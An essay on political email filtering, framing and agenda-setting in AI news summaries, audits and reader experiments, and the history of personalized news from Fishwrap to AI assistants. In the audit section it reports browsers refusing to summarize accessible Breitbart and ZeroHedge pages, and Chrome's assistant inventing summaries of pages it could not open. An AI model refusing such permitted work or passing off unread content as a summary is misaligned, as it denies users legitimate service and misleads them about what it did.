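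On August 28, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Google's parent company that partisan email filtering could count as an unfair or deceptive practice and might lead to an investigation. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), relied on press reports and complaints and did not discuss spamtraps. Ferguson also shifted the argument from senders' losses to recipients' rights, saying that consumers expect to hear from the candidates they choose. According to The American Bazaar, Google replied that it applies the same signals to all senders, such as whether people mark an email as spam. Ferguson has made a similar argument to Apple about how Apple News selects stories, so the theory isn't limited to email.

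Google stopped using SURBL's data, according to a New York Post report reposted by Horton (2025). SURBL had already agreed to remove WinRed from its list. In July 2026, the economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that Republicans had lost 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million to spam filtering during two periods in 2025, according to *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026). That is more than $820 per donation, which seems high for a first gift unless the total includes later giving. In the second period, from June 30 to September 15, first-time donations fell 75 percent below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo combined. The drop wasn't confined to Gmail, which fits a problem with WinRed's reputation better than a decision by Google.

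### Gmail's 2026 program for campaigns

Google brought back its verified sender program on September 8, 2026, two months before the midterm elections. Campaigns must register, pass identity checks and keep their complaint rate below 0.3 percent over any 14-day period, according to *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026). The pilot relied on asking each recipient, but the new terms use complaints from recipients as a group. News reports described the program as a way around the filter, but Mailgun noted that Google's documentation doesn't clearly explain what happens to a verified campaign's mail.

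Reactions didn't divide neatly by party. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a Republican spokesman welcomed the program as a chance to fix years of unfair filtering, while the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called it a "VIP lane" that would flood users with spam. Some Democrats thought it might help their side, which has generally been better at raising money online. The Republican strategist Amanda Elliott saw it as a test of whether Republican emails had been landing in spam because of politics or because of poorly run email operations.

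### Unequal results from equal rules

A filter can treat two parties very differently without anyone intending it. Suppose an email service blocks every sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3 percent. If one party writes only to people who signed up and the other also uses bought lists, the second party will draw more complaints and have more of its mail blocked. That party can fix this by cleaning up its lists.

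The same rule can also produce a gap when both parties behave identically. Suppose 70 percent of a service's users support party A, 30 percent support party B, and both parties email everyone. Users report 0.1 percent of emails from their own party and 0.6 percent of those from the other. Party A's complaint rate is then 0.25 percent and party B's is 0.45 percent, so the service delivers A's mail and blocks B's. Party B's supporters lose mail they wanted because other users reported it. The 2020 study can't distinguish between these two explanations, which call for different remedies.

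People also disagree about what spam is. Iqbal and colleagues cite researchers who define it as unsolicited mail from a sender with no relationship to the recipient. None of the campaign emails in their study were spam by that definition, since every account had subscribed. Google defines spam as content the user doesn't want, which can include mail the user once signed up for.

Senders can reasonably ask for rules they can see and a way to appeal, especially when a few companies handle so much political mail. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* argues that this power is a problem even if the filters have no political motive. But providers need discretion because spammers adapt to any fixed rule. The think tank TechFreedom, which supported Google in court, argued that judges aren't equipped to second-guess filters that change constantly.

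Recipients have the strongest claim, since the filter is supposed to work for them, but they don't all want the same thing. Gmail's response to mail moved out of the spam folder in the 2020 study suggests a filter can let one person's choices outweigh other people's complaints. But that person has to check the spam folder first, which Iqbal and colleagues note people rarely do.

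## Agenda-setting and framing by assistants that summarize

After an assistant selects an item for a brief, it can still place the item at the top or the bottom and describe it in alarming or calm words. A source sets the agenda when what it shows, and how prominently, influences which issues people think are important. It frames an issue when its wording and the aspects it stresses influence how people understand that issue.

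If a morning brief opens with burglary every day for a month, its reader may come to see burglary as the town's main problem without ever being told that it is. This effect is called agenda-setting. Framing is the choice between ways of reporting the same figure, such as "burglaries fell to 320, the lowest number in 12 years" and "burglars broke into 320 homes last year". Persuasion by argument is different because it offers a conclusion and a reason, such as "re-elect the mayor, because burglaries have fallen". A reader can question whether the mayor had anything to do with the fall, whereas the order of a list makes no claim to dispute.

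*Framing Matters* (2026) recounts how the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied framing and found that people decide differently when logically equivalent choices are worded differently. For example, "100 of the 300 patients will be saved" and "200 of the 300 patients will die" describe the same outcome. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested such choices on students, who could open cards with more information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The wording made a 19-point difference in decisions made after opening at most one card, but no clear difference in decisions made after opening more. The students chose how many cards to open, so the extra information may not be the reason. But someone who reads a two-line summary is in a similar position to a student who opened one card.

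*Framing Matters* defines framing strictly, as a change in presentation that leaves the facts the same, and criticizes research on language models for confusing framing with persuasion. Summaries rarely meet this definition because they have to leave facts out. A broader definition that includes the choice of what to stress suits them better.

### One article, two accurate summaries

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town's hospital will close its emergency department at night. The board voted six to three. About four patients a night use the department, and the hospital will spend the savings on two more daytime doctors. The nearest alternative is a 25-minute drive away. A nurses' union expects patients to die on the way, while the hospital's director replies that ambulances already take the most serious cases to a larger hospital. More than 1,100 residents have signed a petition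 against the closure.

An assistant could write:

> The hospital will hire two more daytime doctors by closing its emergency department at night, when about four patients come in. Its director notes that ambulances already take the most serious cases elsewhere.

Or it could write:

> Residents will face a 25-minute drive for emergency care at night after a divided hospital board voted to close the department. Nurses warn that patients will die, and over 1,100 people have signed a petition.

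The article supports every sentence in both summaries, so a fact-checker would pass them. But someone who read only about the doctors would probably think the plan was sensible, and someone who read only about the drive might sign the petition. Neither reader would know that the article also contained the other facts.

### How a summarizer changes a story

An assistant first chooses which sources to summarize. If it finds the hospital's press release and misses the newspaper, the drive and the petition may never appear in its summary. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini on 14,212 queries and found that the three cited substantially different sources. The AI systems gave less visibility to popular and institutional websites and more to Google's own properties. Their results also changed more from one run to the next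 and after small edits to the query, so two neighbors could ask nearly the same question and read different accounts. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of five search systems, found that biases in the choice of sources compound when the system writes its answer.

The order of facts within a story matters, as does the order of the stories themselves. In an audit of browser summaries, described below, one article reported first that a fire was under control and then how it started. The summaries put the outbreak first, which made the text more frightening although the facts were the same. Language models also tend to favor the beginning of what they read. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, split news interviews and product reviews into thirds and measured how closely each summary resembled each third.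 In about 6 percent of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the beginning than to the middle. That would be sensible for a news report, which usually opens with its main point, but a product review may open with praise and mention only at the end the fault that made the buyer return the item.

Summarizing tends to remove qualifications. One article stated that Donald Trump had made few attempts to win back Nikki Haley's supporters, but a summary stated that he had made none. Another article discussed whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks" over 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides. The summaries opened with the claim that the checks were almost certainly not coming.

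Merging is the hardest change to spot. An assistant that combined the two hospital summaries might write that the closure "will pay for two more doctors but has raised safety concerns". The reader could not tell from this that a union predicted deaths or that the director disputed that prediction.

Merging articles can also change their tone. *PolicyStory* (Dar, Singh and Sen, 2025) presents a tool that groups thousands of Indian news articles by topic and uses a small language model to turn them into stories. The tool's account of the 2023 defense budget opens with the morning sun on the ministry and has an official murmuring figures to colleagues. It concludes that the country "was not just spending more, it was spending smarter", a political judgment that the passage doesn't attribute to anyone. Users in a small study liked the clarity of the summaries, but several also stressed the importance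 of citing credible sources.

An advertiser's payment or a government's censorship rules could lead a provider to use any of these mechanisms on purpose, but they can all occur unintentionally too.

### Audits of AI summaries

The largest audit so far is by Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March 2026, they opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and asked each browser's built-in assistant for a summary, collecting 41,331 in total. A language model checked every sentence of the summaries against the original article. Its verdicts matched those of human checkers on 94 percent of 880 sampled sentences.

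On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3 percent, and Chrome had the lowest, at 76.6 percent. Results were similar for articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

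Most of the errors were small. The most common was misattribution, often because a summary merged two speakers and turned "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". Some errors were harmless, such as adding that two Indian stock indexes are Indian. One sentence counted as a contradiction because it corrected the article's wrong title for a book by Anthony Fauci. About 5 percent of the inaccurate sentences, or less than 1 percent of all sentences, contained invented claims, but these appeared in 9 of the 90 summaries that the researchers read closely.

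The summaries were also calmer than the articles. Among articles that expressed anger, 56.1 percent received a less angry summary, while 2.3 percent of the others received a summary that added anger. Summaries reduced fear less often than anger and added it more often. For immigration, crime and the Middle East, they added fear to calm articles at a slightly higher rate than they removed it from fearful ones, though these differences could be due to chance.

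Political slant changed less than the paper's title might suggest. About 31 percent of slanted articles received a more neutral summary, so most kept their slant. When the slant did change, it usually moved toward neutral, and almost 95 percent of neutral articles received neutral summaries. The parties fared differently, though:

| Article's stance | Articles | More neutral summaries, three-browser average | More neutral summaries in Edge |
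|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% |
| Favorable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% |

A person who read only the summaries would therefore miss more of the praise for Republicans than of the criticism. The articles themselves probably account for some of this difference. When Xia and colleagues read 20 of them closely, they found that praise often took the form of one-sided quotations or selective emphasis, which a summary easily evens out, while criticism was usually the main content of the article. Criticism of Democrats was also more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, and side themes are easy to drop.

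That explanation doesn't fully account for Edge. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but occasionally calls it neutral instead. It did so in 6.6 percent of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of those of pro-Democratic ones. The researchers think Edge may be biased toward toning down pro-Republican content, though they can't see its instructions or training.

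These results exclude the right-wing sites Breitbart and ZeroHedge. Xia and colleagues had planned to include them, but the browsers consistently declined to summarize the sites' pages, even though the articles were accessible. For someone who relies on such summaries, these refusals matter more than any change in tone.

The 2025 study by Alessa and colleagues used older and smaller models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and a narrower measure. It counted a change of framing whenever a summary's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) differed from the original's, which happened in 21.86 percent of summaries. In the browser audit, about 17 percent of all summaries were less negative than the article and 4 to 5 percent were more negative, or roughly 22 percent in total. The two studies used different texts and classifiers, so the similar totals may be a coincidence. In the older models' summaries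 of news interviews, shifts from neutral to negative were nearly as common as shifts from negative to neutral, while the 2026 browsers' summaries mostly shifted toward neutral.

### Why the accuracy figures differ

Broadcasters' audits have reached much more negative conclusions. In the BBC's February 2025 study, journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). The journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers. According to The Hill's *'Significant inaccuracies' found in AI-generated news summaries*, 19 percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

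The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) then repeated the exercise with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concluded that AI assistants routinely misrepresent the news in every language and on every platform tested. EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing was the main cause, with problems in 31 percent of answers. Gemini raised that figure, with sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with under 25 percent for each of the other assistants. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reports major accuracy errors in 20 percent of answers.

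Most of the gap between 82.8 percent accurate and 45 percent faulty probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured. The tools may also have improved somewhat, since the broadcasters tested earlier versions. ASIS reports that significant issues fell from 51 percent in the BBC's study to 37 percent for comparable questions in the EBU's.

The tasks were different because a browser summarizes a page that is already open, while an assistant answering a question has to find its sources first. Most chatbot errors in the study by Suzgun and colleagues came from that search. A personal AI intermediary does both jobs, so the browser figure is too optimistic for a brief that it compiles from the web.

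The unit of counting matters even more, since Xia and colleagues counted sentences and the broadcasters counted whole answers. The summaries in the hand-checked sample averaged about ten sentences. If each sentence has an 82.8 percent chance of being supported, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.828^10, or about 15 percent. The actual share of summaries with no unsupported sentence was 12.1 percent in Chrome, 25.3 percent in Edge and 42.1 percent in Comet. The same calculation for contradicted sentences, which made up 2.5 percent of the total, implies that about 22 percent of ten-sentence summaries contain at least one. That is close to the EBU's 20 percent, although many of the contradictions were trivial and the EBU counted only major errors.

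The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the report has a longer list of possible faults, including an over-confident tone and refusing to answer legitimate questions, so an answer can have a significant issue without containing a false sentence.

When a test to confirm that the visitor was human blocked a page, Chrome's assistant sometimes wrote a plausible summary of it anyway. Xia and colleagues excluded these summaries from the browser figures, which makes sense in a study of how faithfully browsers summarize articles, but an ordinary user would have had no warning that the assistant hadn't read the page.

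Sentence-by-sentence checking also can't detect a misleading omission. Both hospital summaries would score 100 percent.

### Experiments on readers

Audits measure how summaries change the text but don't measure their effect on readers. Randomized experiments since 2025 suggest that one-sided summaries change readers' opinions, usually by a small amount.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that contained only information from the results but stressed only the benefits or only the harms.

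Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Those who saw a summary of the benefits rated it 0.38 points higher than those who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation and occurred even though the opposing evidence was on the same page. Summaries of harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly when it was about harms.

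The researchers had told the model to cover only one side, which commercial assistants don't normally do, so the study may overstate the effect of ordinary summaries. It may also understate the effect, because participants could read the other results, while the user of a morning brief may see nothing else. Part of the effect was persuasion by argument, since a claim that raw milk prevents allergies is a reason to drink it. The researchers measured opinions within minutes, so the study doesn't show how long the shift lasts.

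Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested summaries written without instructions to be one-sided. They gave 1,912 Americans accounts of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

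| Account | Average opinion afterward |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |

The default version moved opinion by a tenth of a point, about as far as the deliberately conservative one did in the other direction. The effect was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison was with Wikipedia, so the result could partly reflect a slant in Wikipedia's accounts. In AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias*, senior author Daniel Karell called the effects modest but said they "could compound" in people who often use chatbots for facts, which the experiment didn't test. A small effect could still matter if one model writes for many millions of people, because its slant pushes them all the same way, while the slants of rival newspapers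 partly cancel out.

Rewriting can also make people more receptive. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a language model tone down ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal outlet MSNBC. In their first experiment, the model only replaced charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". This had no significant effect on how trustworthy or biased 176 conservatives found the headlines.

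In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences. For example, it changed "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". Trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale among conservatives and by 0.16 among liberals. The effect was largest among people who distrusted the media.

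Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments with language models simulating each participant. The simulated conservatives responded strongly to the word swaps that had not moved the real ones. A provider that tested its wording only on such simulations would be wrong about how real conservatives respond.

Framing doesn't always work, either. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), people made 2,400 judgments about whether claims were true. The wording affected how often they accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on true ones. The effect appeared only among people who already knew the topic well. In the search experiment, however, the summaries about benefits worked best on people who knew little. These mixed results make it hard to predict who is most at risk.

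None of these experiments tested agenda-setting directly, because none asked readers which issues they considered most important. The placement finding comes closest, but it concerns opinions on a topic the reader was already looking at.

### Is neutral wording a frame?

Many providers would answer concerns about framing by making their assistants as neutral as possible, and there is a good case for this. In the browser audit, summaries left out the clickbait or sensationalism in 87 percent of the articles that used it, and were clearer than the original for 80 percent of unclear articles. Angry and partisan coverage puts many people off the news, so calmer summaries might bring some of them back. People who disagree about politics can also often agree that one wording is more loaded than another. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which tests how language models respond to politically loaded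 questions, uses the wording of national election surveys as its baseline and calls it the closest available approximation to neutral. This is a sensible standard because a phrase can be fairer than the alternatives without being free of all perspective.

The opposing argument is that removing emotion also removes information. Xia and colleagues point out that readers learn how important and urgent an event is from journalists' tone and emphasis, and that open partisanship can make a writer's perspective easier to see. If a factory has poisoned a river and the people downstream are furious, a summary that mentions "concerns about water quality" understates what happened. It also favors the factory, even if the assistant summarizes every story in the same calm style.

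The headline experiment illustrates the problem. The rewritten headline omits who views Trump's stance as permitting discrimination, whereas the original was plainly a columnist's opinion. When conservatives compared the rewritten headlines with the originals, they judged 38 percent of the time that a factual claim had changed. The model's instructions were to lower the emotional intensity and match "a conservative communication style", rather than to use neutral wording. Conservatives' greater trust is therefore evidence that the wording suited them, not that it was neutral.

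The critics are right that neutral wording is a frame, since it affects what readers think and leaves things out, but that doesn't make every frame equally good. Attribution can preserve much of what a calm style loses. A summary can report that the nurses' union expects deaths and that the director disputes this, without sounding alarmed or reducing the dispute to "concerns". This takes a few more words, which add up in a brief that covers 25 items.

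Even-handedness is also easier to test than neutrality. An auditor could take one article, swap the names of the parties and compare the summaries of the two versions. If an assistant softened the praise only when it was for Republicans, the rest of the article could not be the cause, because it would be the same in both versions.

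## The Daily Me: prediction and record

The "Daily Me" is a newspaper made for a single reader. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the phrase famous in his 1995 book *Being Digital*, but the idea was older. By the spring of 1993 his colleague Walter Bender had spent 12 years on a newspaper "with a readership of one", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *MIT Explores `Personalized' Journals*. Bender thought most people had little interest in the world around them, and he wanted to make the news more relevant to their lives. A 1993 magazine article, quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, describes the Daily Me giving one paper to a Red Sox fan at a patent law firm and another to a follower of music and arena football, with only some stories in common.

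### What Negroponte predicted

Negroponte imagined an agent that reads every newspaper and newswire, catches every television and radio broadcast, and writes a personalized summary. Elon University's *Chapter 12* reproduces the passage, in which he calls the result a newspaper "in an edition of one". He expected agents to read whole stories only in the distant future. Until then, filters would use headers, which are short descriptions attached to each story. He also thought readers might pay the Boston Globe far more for ten pages that suited them than for a hundred.

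He didn't expect people to want this all the time. On a Sunday afternoon they might prefer a "Daily Us", full of things they didn't know they were interested in. He therefore proposed a knob for adjusting personalization and a slider running from left to right, "both literally and politically", that would modify stories about public affairs. Users of 2026 assistants can get much the same effect by asking for a conservative or a liberal account.

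Negroponte also considered where the filtering would happen. In one version, recorded by Elon University, The New York Times broadcasts perhaps 5,000 stories to everybody and the reader's own receiver picks out a few, so the newspaper has no control over the selection. He expected this design to exist alongside filtering by the sender.

### How Fishwrap worked

In the fall of 1992, Bender and the researcher Pascal Chesnais asked freshmen in an MIT seminar to design a newspaper of the future. The students proposed one for new arrivals, with news from home. One student, Brad Bartley, came from Quapaw, Oklahoma (population 985), which the Boston media rarely mentioned. The newspaper, Fishwrap, went online in October 1993.

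Readers entered their hometown, academic interests and personal interests. Fishwrap then searched for matching keywords in more than 4,000 wire stories a day, according to MIT News' *Freshman publishing experiment offers made-to-order newspapers*. Each edition took one to five minutes to appear. The program also adapted to what people read. *The Daily Me* (Harper, 1997) describes how Chesnais began reading about Rwanda when the genocide started in 1994, because his sister was there. Stories about the country rose in his edition, then sank after she left and he read fewer of them.

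Fishwrap could reorder a reader's topics but couldn't predict new ones. Someone expecting a visitor from Madagascar had to add a section on the country and delete it afterward. Sheena (1996), in *About Time for News*, tried to fix this with "sensors" that searched the reader's web browsing, bookmarks, calendar and email for clues to new topics. A calendar entry counted for more than a web page because it was short and specific. Readers had to switch the sensors on, and they could inspect or erase what the sensors had recorded. Google's Daily Brief now draws on some of the same sources.

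Another program, PLUM, related distant disasters to the reader's home. When floods hit China in 1995, it showed readers in Boston that more than 14,000 people in their city spoke Chinese, and it drew the flooded area over a map of the city. PLUM was an early attempt to rewrite news for a particular audience, though it mostly added facts to a finished story.

A survey found that students worried about losing touch with events outside their own interests, so the Fishwrap team added a shared front page. Any reader could put a story on it, and stories that too few people read dropped off after 36 hours. On the day of the Oklahoma City bombing, news of the attack ranked second, behind a story about the mugging of Big Bird. About a third of the front-page stories resembled those in an ordinary newspaper, according to *The Promise of the Daily Me* (Lasica, 2001). Some 650 people tried Fishwrap in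 its first five months, about 200 of them more than once, and it still had only a little over 700 subscribers in 1997.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against the Daily Me in his book *Republic.com* (2001). Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, gives a shorter version, which has four steps:

1. New technology lets people decide in advance almost everything they read, hear and watch.
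2. Many of them will choose topics and opinions they already find congenial.
3. They will spend less time with newspapers, magazines and broadcasters that serve a general audience, so they will have fewer unplanned encounters and fewer experiences in common.
4. Self-government in a diverse society needs both.

He concluded that a good system of communication requires more than free individual choice. His model for unplanned encounters was the street, since American law keeps streets and parks open to speakers and people on their way to work come across protests they didn't seek out. A newspaper does something similar when a story about Somalia catches the eye of someone who bought it for the sports pages. Shared experiences also matter, because people who have none may struggle to solve common problems or even to understand each other.

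Sunstein added that like-minded people who talk to each other become more extreme. *Republic.com 2.0* (Sunstein, 2007) describes an experiment in which liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. Afterward, each group's anonymous opinions were more extreme and more alike. This is good evidence about discussion groups but weaker evidence about the Daily Me, whose reader is alone. One-sided reading might have a similar effect, since it also supplies more arguments for one side, but without the social pressure to keep up with the group.

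Critics disputed each step of the argument. In *Whose Republic?*, Chander pointed out that the filters of 2002 matched keywords and could not recognize viewpoints or sarcasm, so a reader who asked for news about the Middle East would get all sides. Chander expected this limit to last until "the next revolution in artificial intelligence applications", so language models have removed this objection. On people's choices, Chander cited a survey in which half the members of online groups said the Internet had helped them meet people they would not otherwise have met.

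Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, replied that shared experience also comes from everyday life and may even be growing. Jacobs, in *Different Media*, noted that extremist groups had recruited successfully without the Internet. Chander questioned the value of the experiences Sunstein wanted to preserve, arguing that minorities saw little of their own lives in the mass media, which for them amounted to a "Daily Them". That is a strong objection to nostalgia for old newspapers, but it doesn't show that a society can do without any common source of news.

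### Pariser's filter bubble

In Sunstein's account, readers mostly choose what to see. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser described websites that choose for them, using their past behavior and that of similar people to predict what they will want. In an extract in *Cause for Concern*, Pariser names three ways in which this differs from picking a partisan newspaper: each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it, and never chose to enter it. Viewers of Fox News know what kind of channel they have turned on, but a friend of Pariser's who wasn't a stockbroker never learned why she got unusually investment-oriented information about the oil company BP.

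The two problems call for different remedies. A reader who has ticked only "sports" can tick another box, but someone who doesn't know that a site has classified them as an investor has no reason to correct the label. The two problems can be hard to tell apart, though. Sunstein also criticized recommendations based on what similar people like, saying they narrowed people's reading "by free choice". That seems only partly right, because the software chose the next columnist after the reader chose the first.

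An AI assistant combines both kinds of selection. Its user can state some interests in plain words, while the model infers the rest.

### What became of personalized news

Companies tried for three decades to turn the Daily Me into a business, with these results:

| Service | What it personalized | Audience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCast (1996) | News, sports and stocks on a screen saver | Over 2 million downloads within a year | Turned down $500 million in 1997 and sold for $7 million two years later |
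| Infobeat (1996) | Daily email from 20 news categories | Over 3.5 million subscriptions in three years | An early success |
| My Yahoo, My Excite and similar pages (from 1996) | Topics, stocks and teams from a checklist | 5 to 10 percent of the portals' users | Modest success by 2001 |
| MyCNN (1997) | 300 news categories | Over a million registered users | Closed in July 2001 |
| Zite (bought by CNN in 2011) | Sources and topics, learned from reading | Smaller than Flipboard's 100 million users | Sold to Flipboard in 2014, then closed |
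| Artifact (2023) | A news feed, learned from reading | "A core group of users" | Closed after a year |

PointCast's constant downloads clogged slow connections, and its categories were too broad. The portals' checklists bored people. Lasica (2001), in *The second coming of personalized news*, also found that most news, apart from financial news, was hard to sort because readers wanted to search by place, author, subject and type of story. Many readers couldn't say in advance what they would want. Jonathan Klein, who ran a video news site, told Lasica that someone who hadn't ticked the box for law might still want to know that the Supreme Court was about to decide a presidential election.

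MyCNN's closure is poor evidence of weak demand, because its corporate owner moved the million users to a sister site with ten news categories. Newspapers disagreed about whether personal pages were worth the cost. The Washington Post launched one in June 2001 with more than 500 choices, including local school report cards and traffic. That summer the head of The New York Times's digital business said such pages added costs without a return, but by 2007 the paper offered its own page, "My Times".

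Zite replaced the checklist by learning which sources and topics each person liked. Poynter's *CNN acquires iPad news app Zite* reported that CNN could use the technology on its own site, but CNN never did, according to SiliconANGLE (2014), and the app's growth slowed. Fortune's *Flipboard buys Zite news app from CNN* (2014) quotes a Flipboard spokesperson as saying that Zite's value was "in the technology" rather than in its audience. Artifact, from the founders of Instagram, went further by summarizing articles in a few bullet points (Neowin, *Instagram cofounders' news app Artifact is shutting down*). It closed because its founders concluded that the market was too small to justify more investment (The Decoder, *AI-curated news app Artifact shuts down after one year*). Google News, which by 2007 let readers set up a page around their own interests, has lasted, probably in part because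 Google doesn't need it to pay for itself.

Sunstein quoted the head of Excite as saying that 43 percent of its users had personalized their experience, but that could mean adding a horoscope. In a February 2001 survey that Lasica cites, a third of American Internet users had set preferences for the information they received, and 23 percent of those, or about 8 percent of all American Internet users, got customized news.

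Personalized news did reach a mass audience through social media, whose automatic selection spread much further than Negroponte's knob. By the time of Pariser's book, 36 percent of Americans under 30 got news from social networking sites. They didn't have to fill in a checklist, because the feed selected stories based on their friends and clicks.

### How narrow did the news become?

A person's news can narrow at several points, and only some of them involve an algorithm. In an invented example, a reader agrees with half of all political stories. Her friends and the pages she follows post 100 stories in a day, and she agrees with 60. The feed shows her 20 of these, and she agrees with 14. She opens five and agrees with four. The share she agrees with has risen from 50 to 80 percent, with ten points coming from her choice of whom to follow, ten from the algorithm and ten from her choice of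 what to open. A study of only what she read would show the 80 percent but not how much each step contributed. The algorithm's ten points may also partly reflect her own choices, if it learned from her earlier clicks.

Evidence from Facebook suggests that feeds narrowed news less than Sunstein and Pariser feared. The Cato Institute, a think tank, describes a study by three communication scholars who followed the same people through the 2016 US presidential campaign. People who used Facebook for news were more likely to see both news that supported their views and news that contradicted them. Over time they saw more news that contradicted their views, and this was associated with a modest decline in polarization.

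Because the scholars tracked the same people over time, their results are more informative than a single survey. But they didn't assign anyone to use Facebook, so people who were already curious about the other side may account for some of the pattern. The Cato Institute also has a reason to stress reassuring findings, since it cites the study in an argument against government control of online speech. A Facebook feed in 2016 was full of posts from relatives and old classmates, some of whom held other views. A morning brief lacks that accidental variety unless its designers add a source of it. The assistant in the example above also takes over most of the choices, since it finds and picks the stories, and the user may read whatever arrives.

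### What AI assistants change

Assistants remove several of the problems that made earlier services fail. They can infer interests from mail and calendars, so readers don't have to fill in a checklist. They can also tell articles apart by content. In 2001 the journalist Andrew Leonard complained to Lasica that a search for stories about Taiwan and semiconductors returned 50 articles when the reader wanted the one good one. A language model can read all 50 and either pick one or combine them. It can also rewrite a story for each reader at little cost, which partly makes up for the shortage of suitable articles.

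An AI assistant can't make up for missing reporting. Even with access to Oklahoma's wire news, Bartley rarely found much of interest in his local section. An assistant could search Quapaw's public records for him, but somebody still has to attend the meeting or call the sheriff. Predicting new interests also remains hard. John Funk, Infobeat's founder, asked Lasica, "how do you tell a bot to fetch you something you don't know about?" Artifact's failure suggests that summaries alone don't make personalized news profitable, although an assistant that also handles mail and errands may not need its news service to be profitable.

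Research on rewriting has only begun to test Negroponte's slider. Feroz and Kunst's experiment on headlines suggests that fitted wording could lead people to sources they would otherwise avoid, which counts against Sunstein's worry about congenial reading. But when Yu and colleagues had models write versions for different audiences, the versions left out different facts. Two neighbors who read different versions would share a topic but not the information they needed to discuss it.

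Editors in the 1990s argued about when to override a reader's preferences. Leah Gentry, the managing editor of Excite, told Harper that she would send everyone the news of a president's assassination, but she wasn't sure about a plane crash. Melinda McAdams, who had worked on The Washington Post's online service, didn't want such bulletins. She said she would never have only one source of news, so she would already have heard. Under full filtering, her assistant would be her only source, and she would depend on it to decide whether to mention the crash.

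## Exposure diversity and serendipity as design goals

Software that knows a reader's habits can show them unfamiliar material as well as more of the same. Designers who want to broaden what people see often aim for exposure diversity, the variety of topics, sources and viewpoints a person actually encounters. Yu and colleagues take the term from the media scholar Philip Napoli, who distinguished it from source diversity (who produces the news) and content diversity (what they produce).

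A town with ten news outlets that all print the same wire stories has many sources but little variety in its supply of news. If the ten outlets print very different stories but a resident's assistant draws on only two of them, the supply is varied but the resident's exposure is narrow. An eleventh outlet would broaden that exposure only if the assistant used it.

Serendipity means finding something unexpected and valuing it. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), an interview study, describes it as coming across something unintentionally that feels "fortuitous, refreshing, and enriching". Engineers use simpler definitions. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) defines it as unexpectedness combined with relevance, and states that industry's main goal is to show more serendipitous items without losing clicks or revenue.

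### Why random stories are not enough

Adding random stories to a person's news briefing produces surprises, but few that the person values. Suppose 1,000 of today's stories lie outside their usual reading, and they would be glad to have read 30 of them. If an assistant adds one of the 1,000 at random each morning, they will be glad to have read the addition only about once a month. To do better, the assistant has to predict which unfamiliar stories will suit them, using the same knowledge of the person that can make a briefing too narrow.

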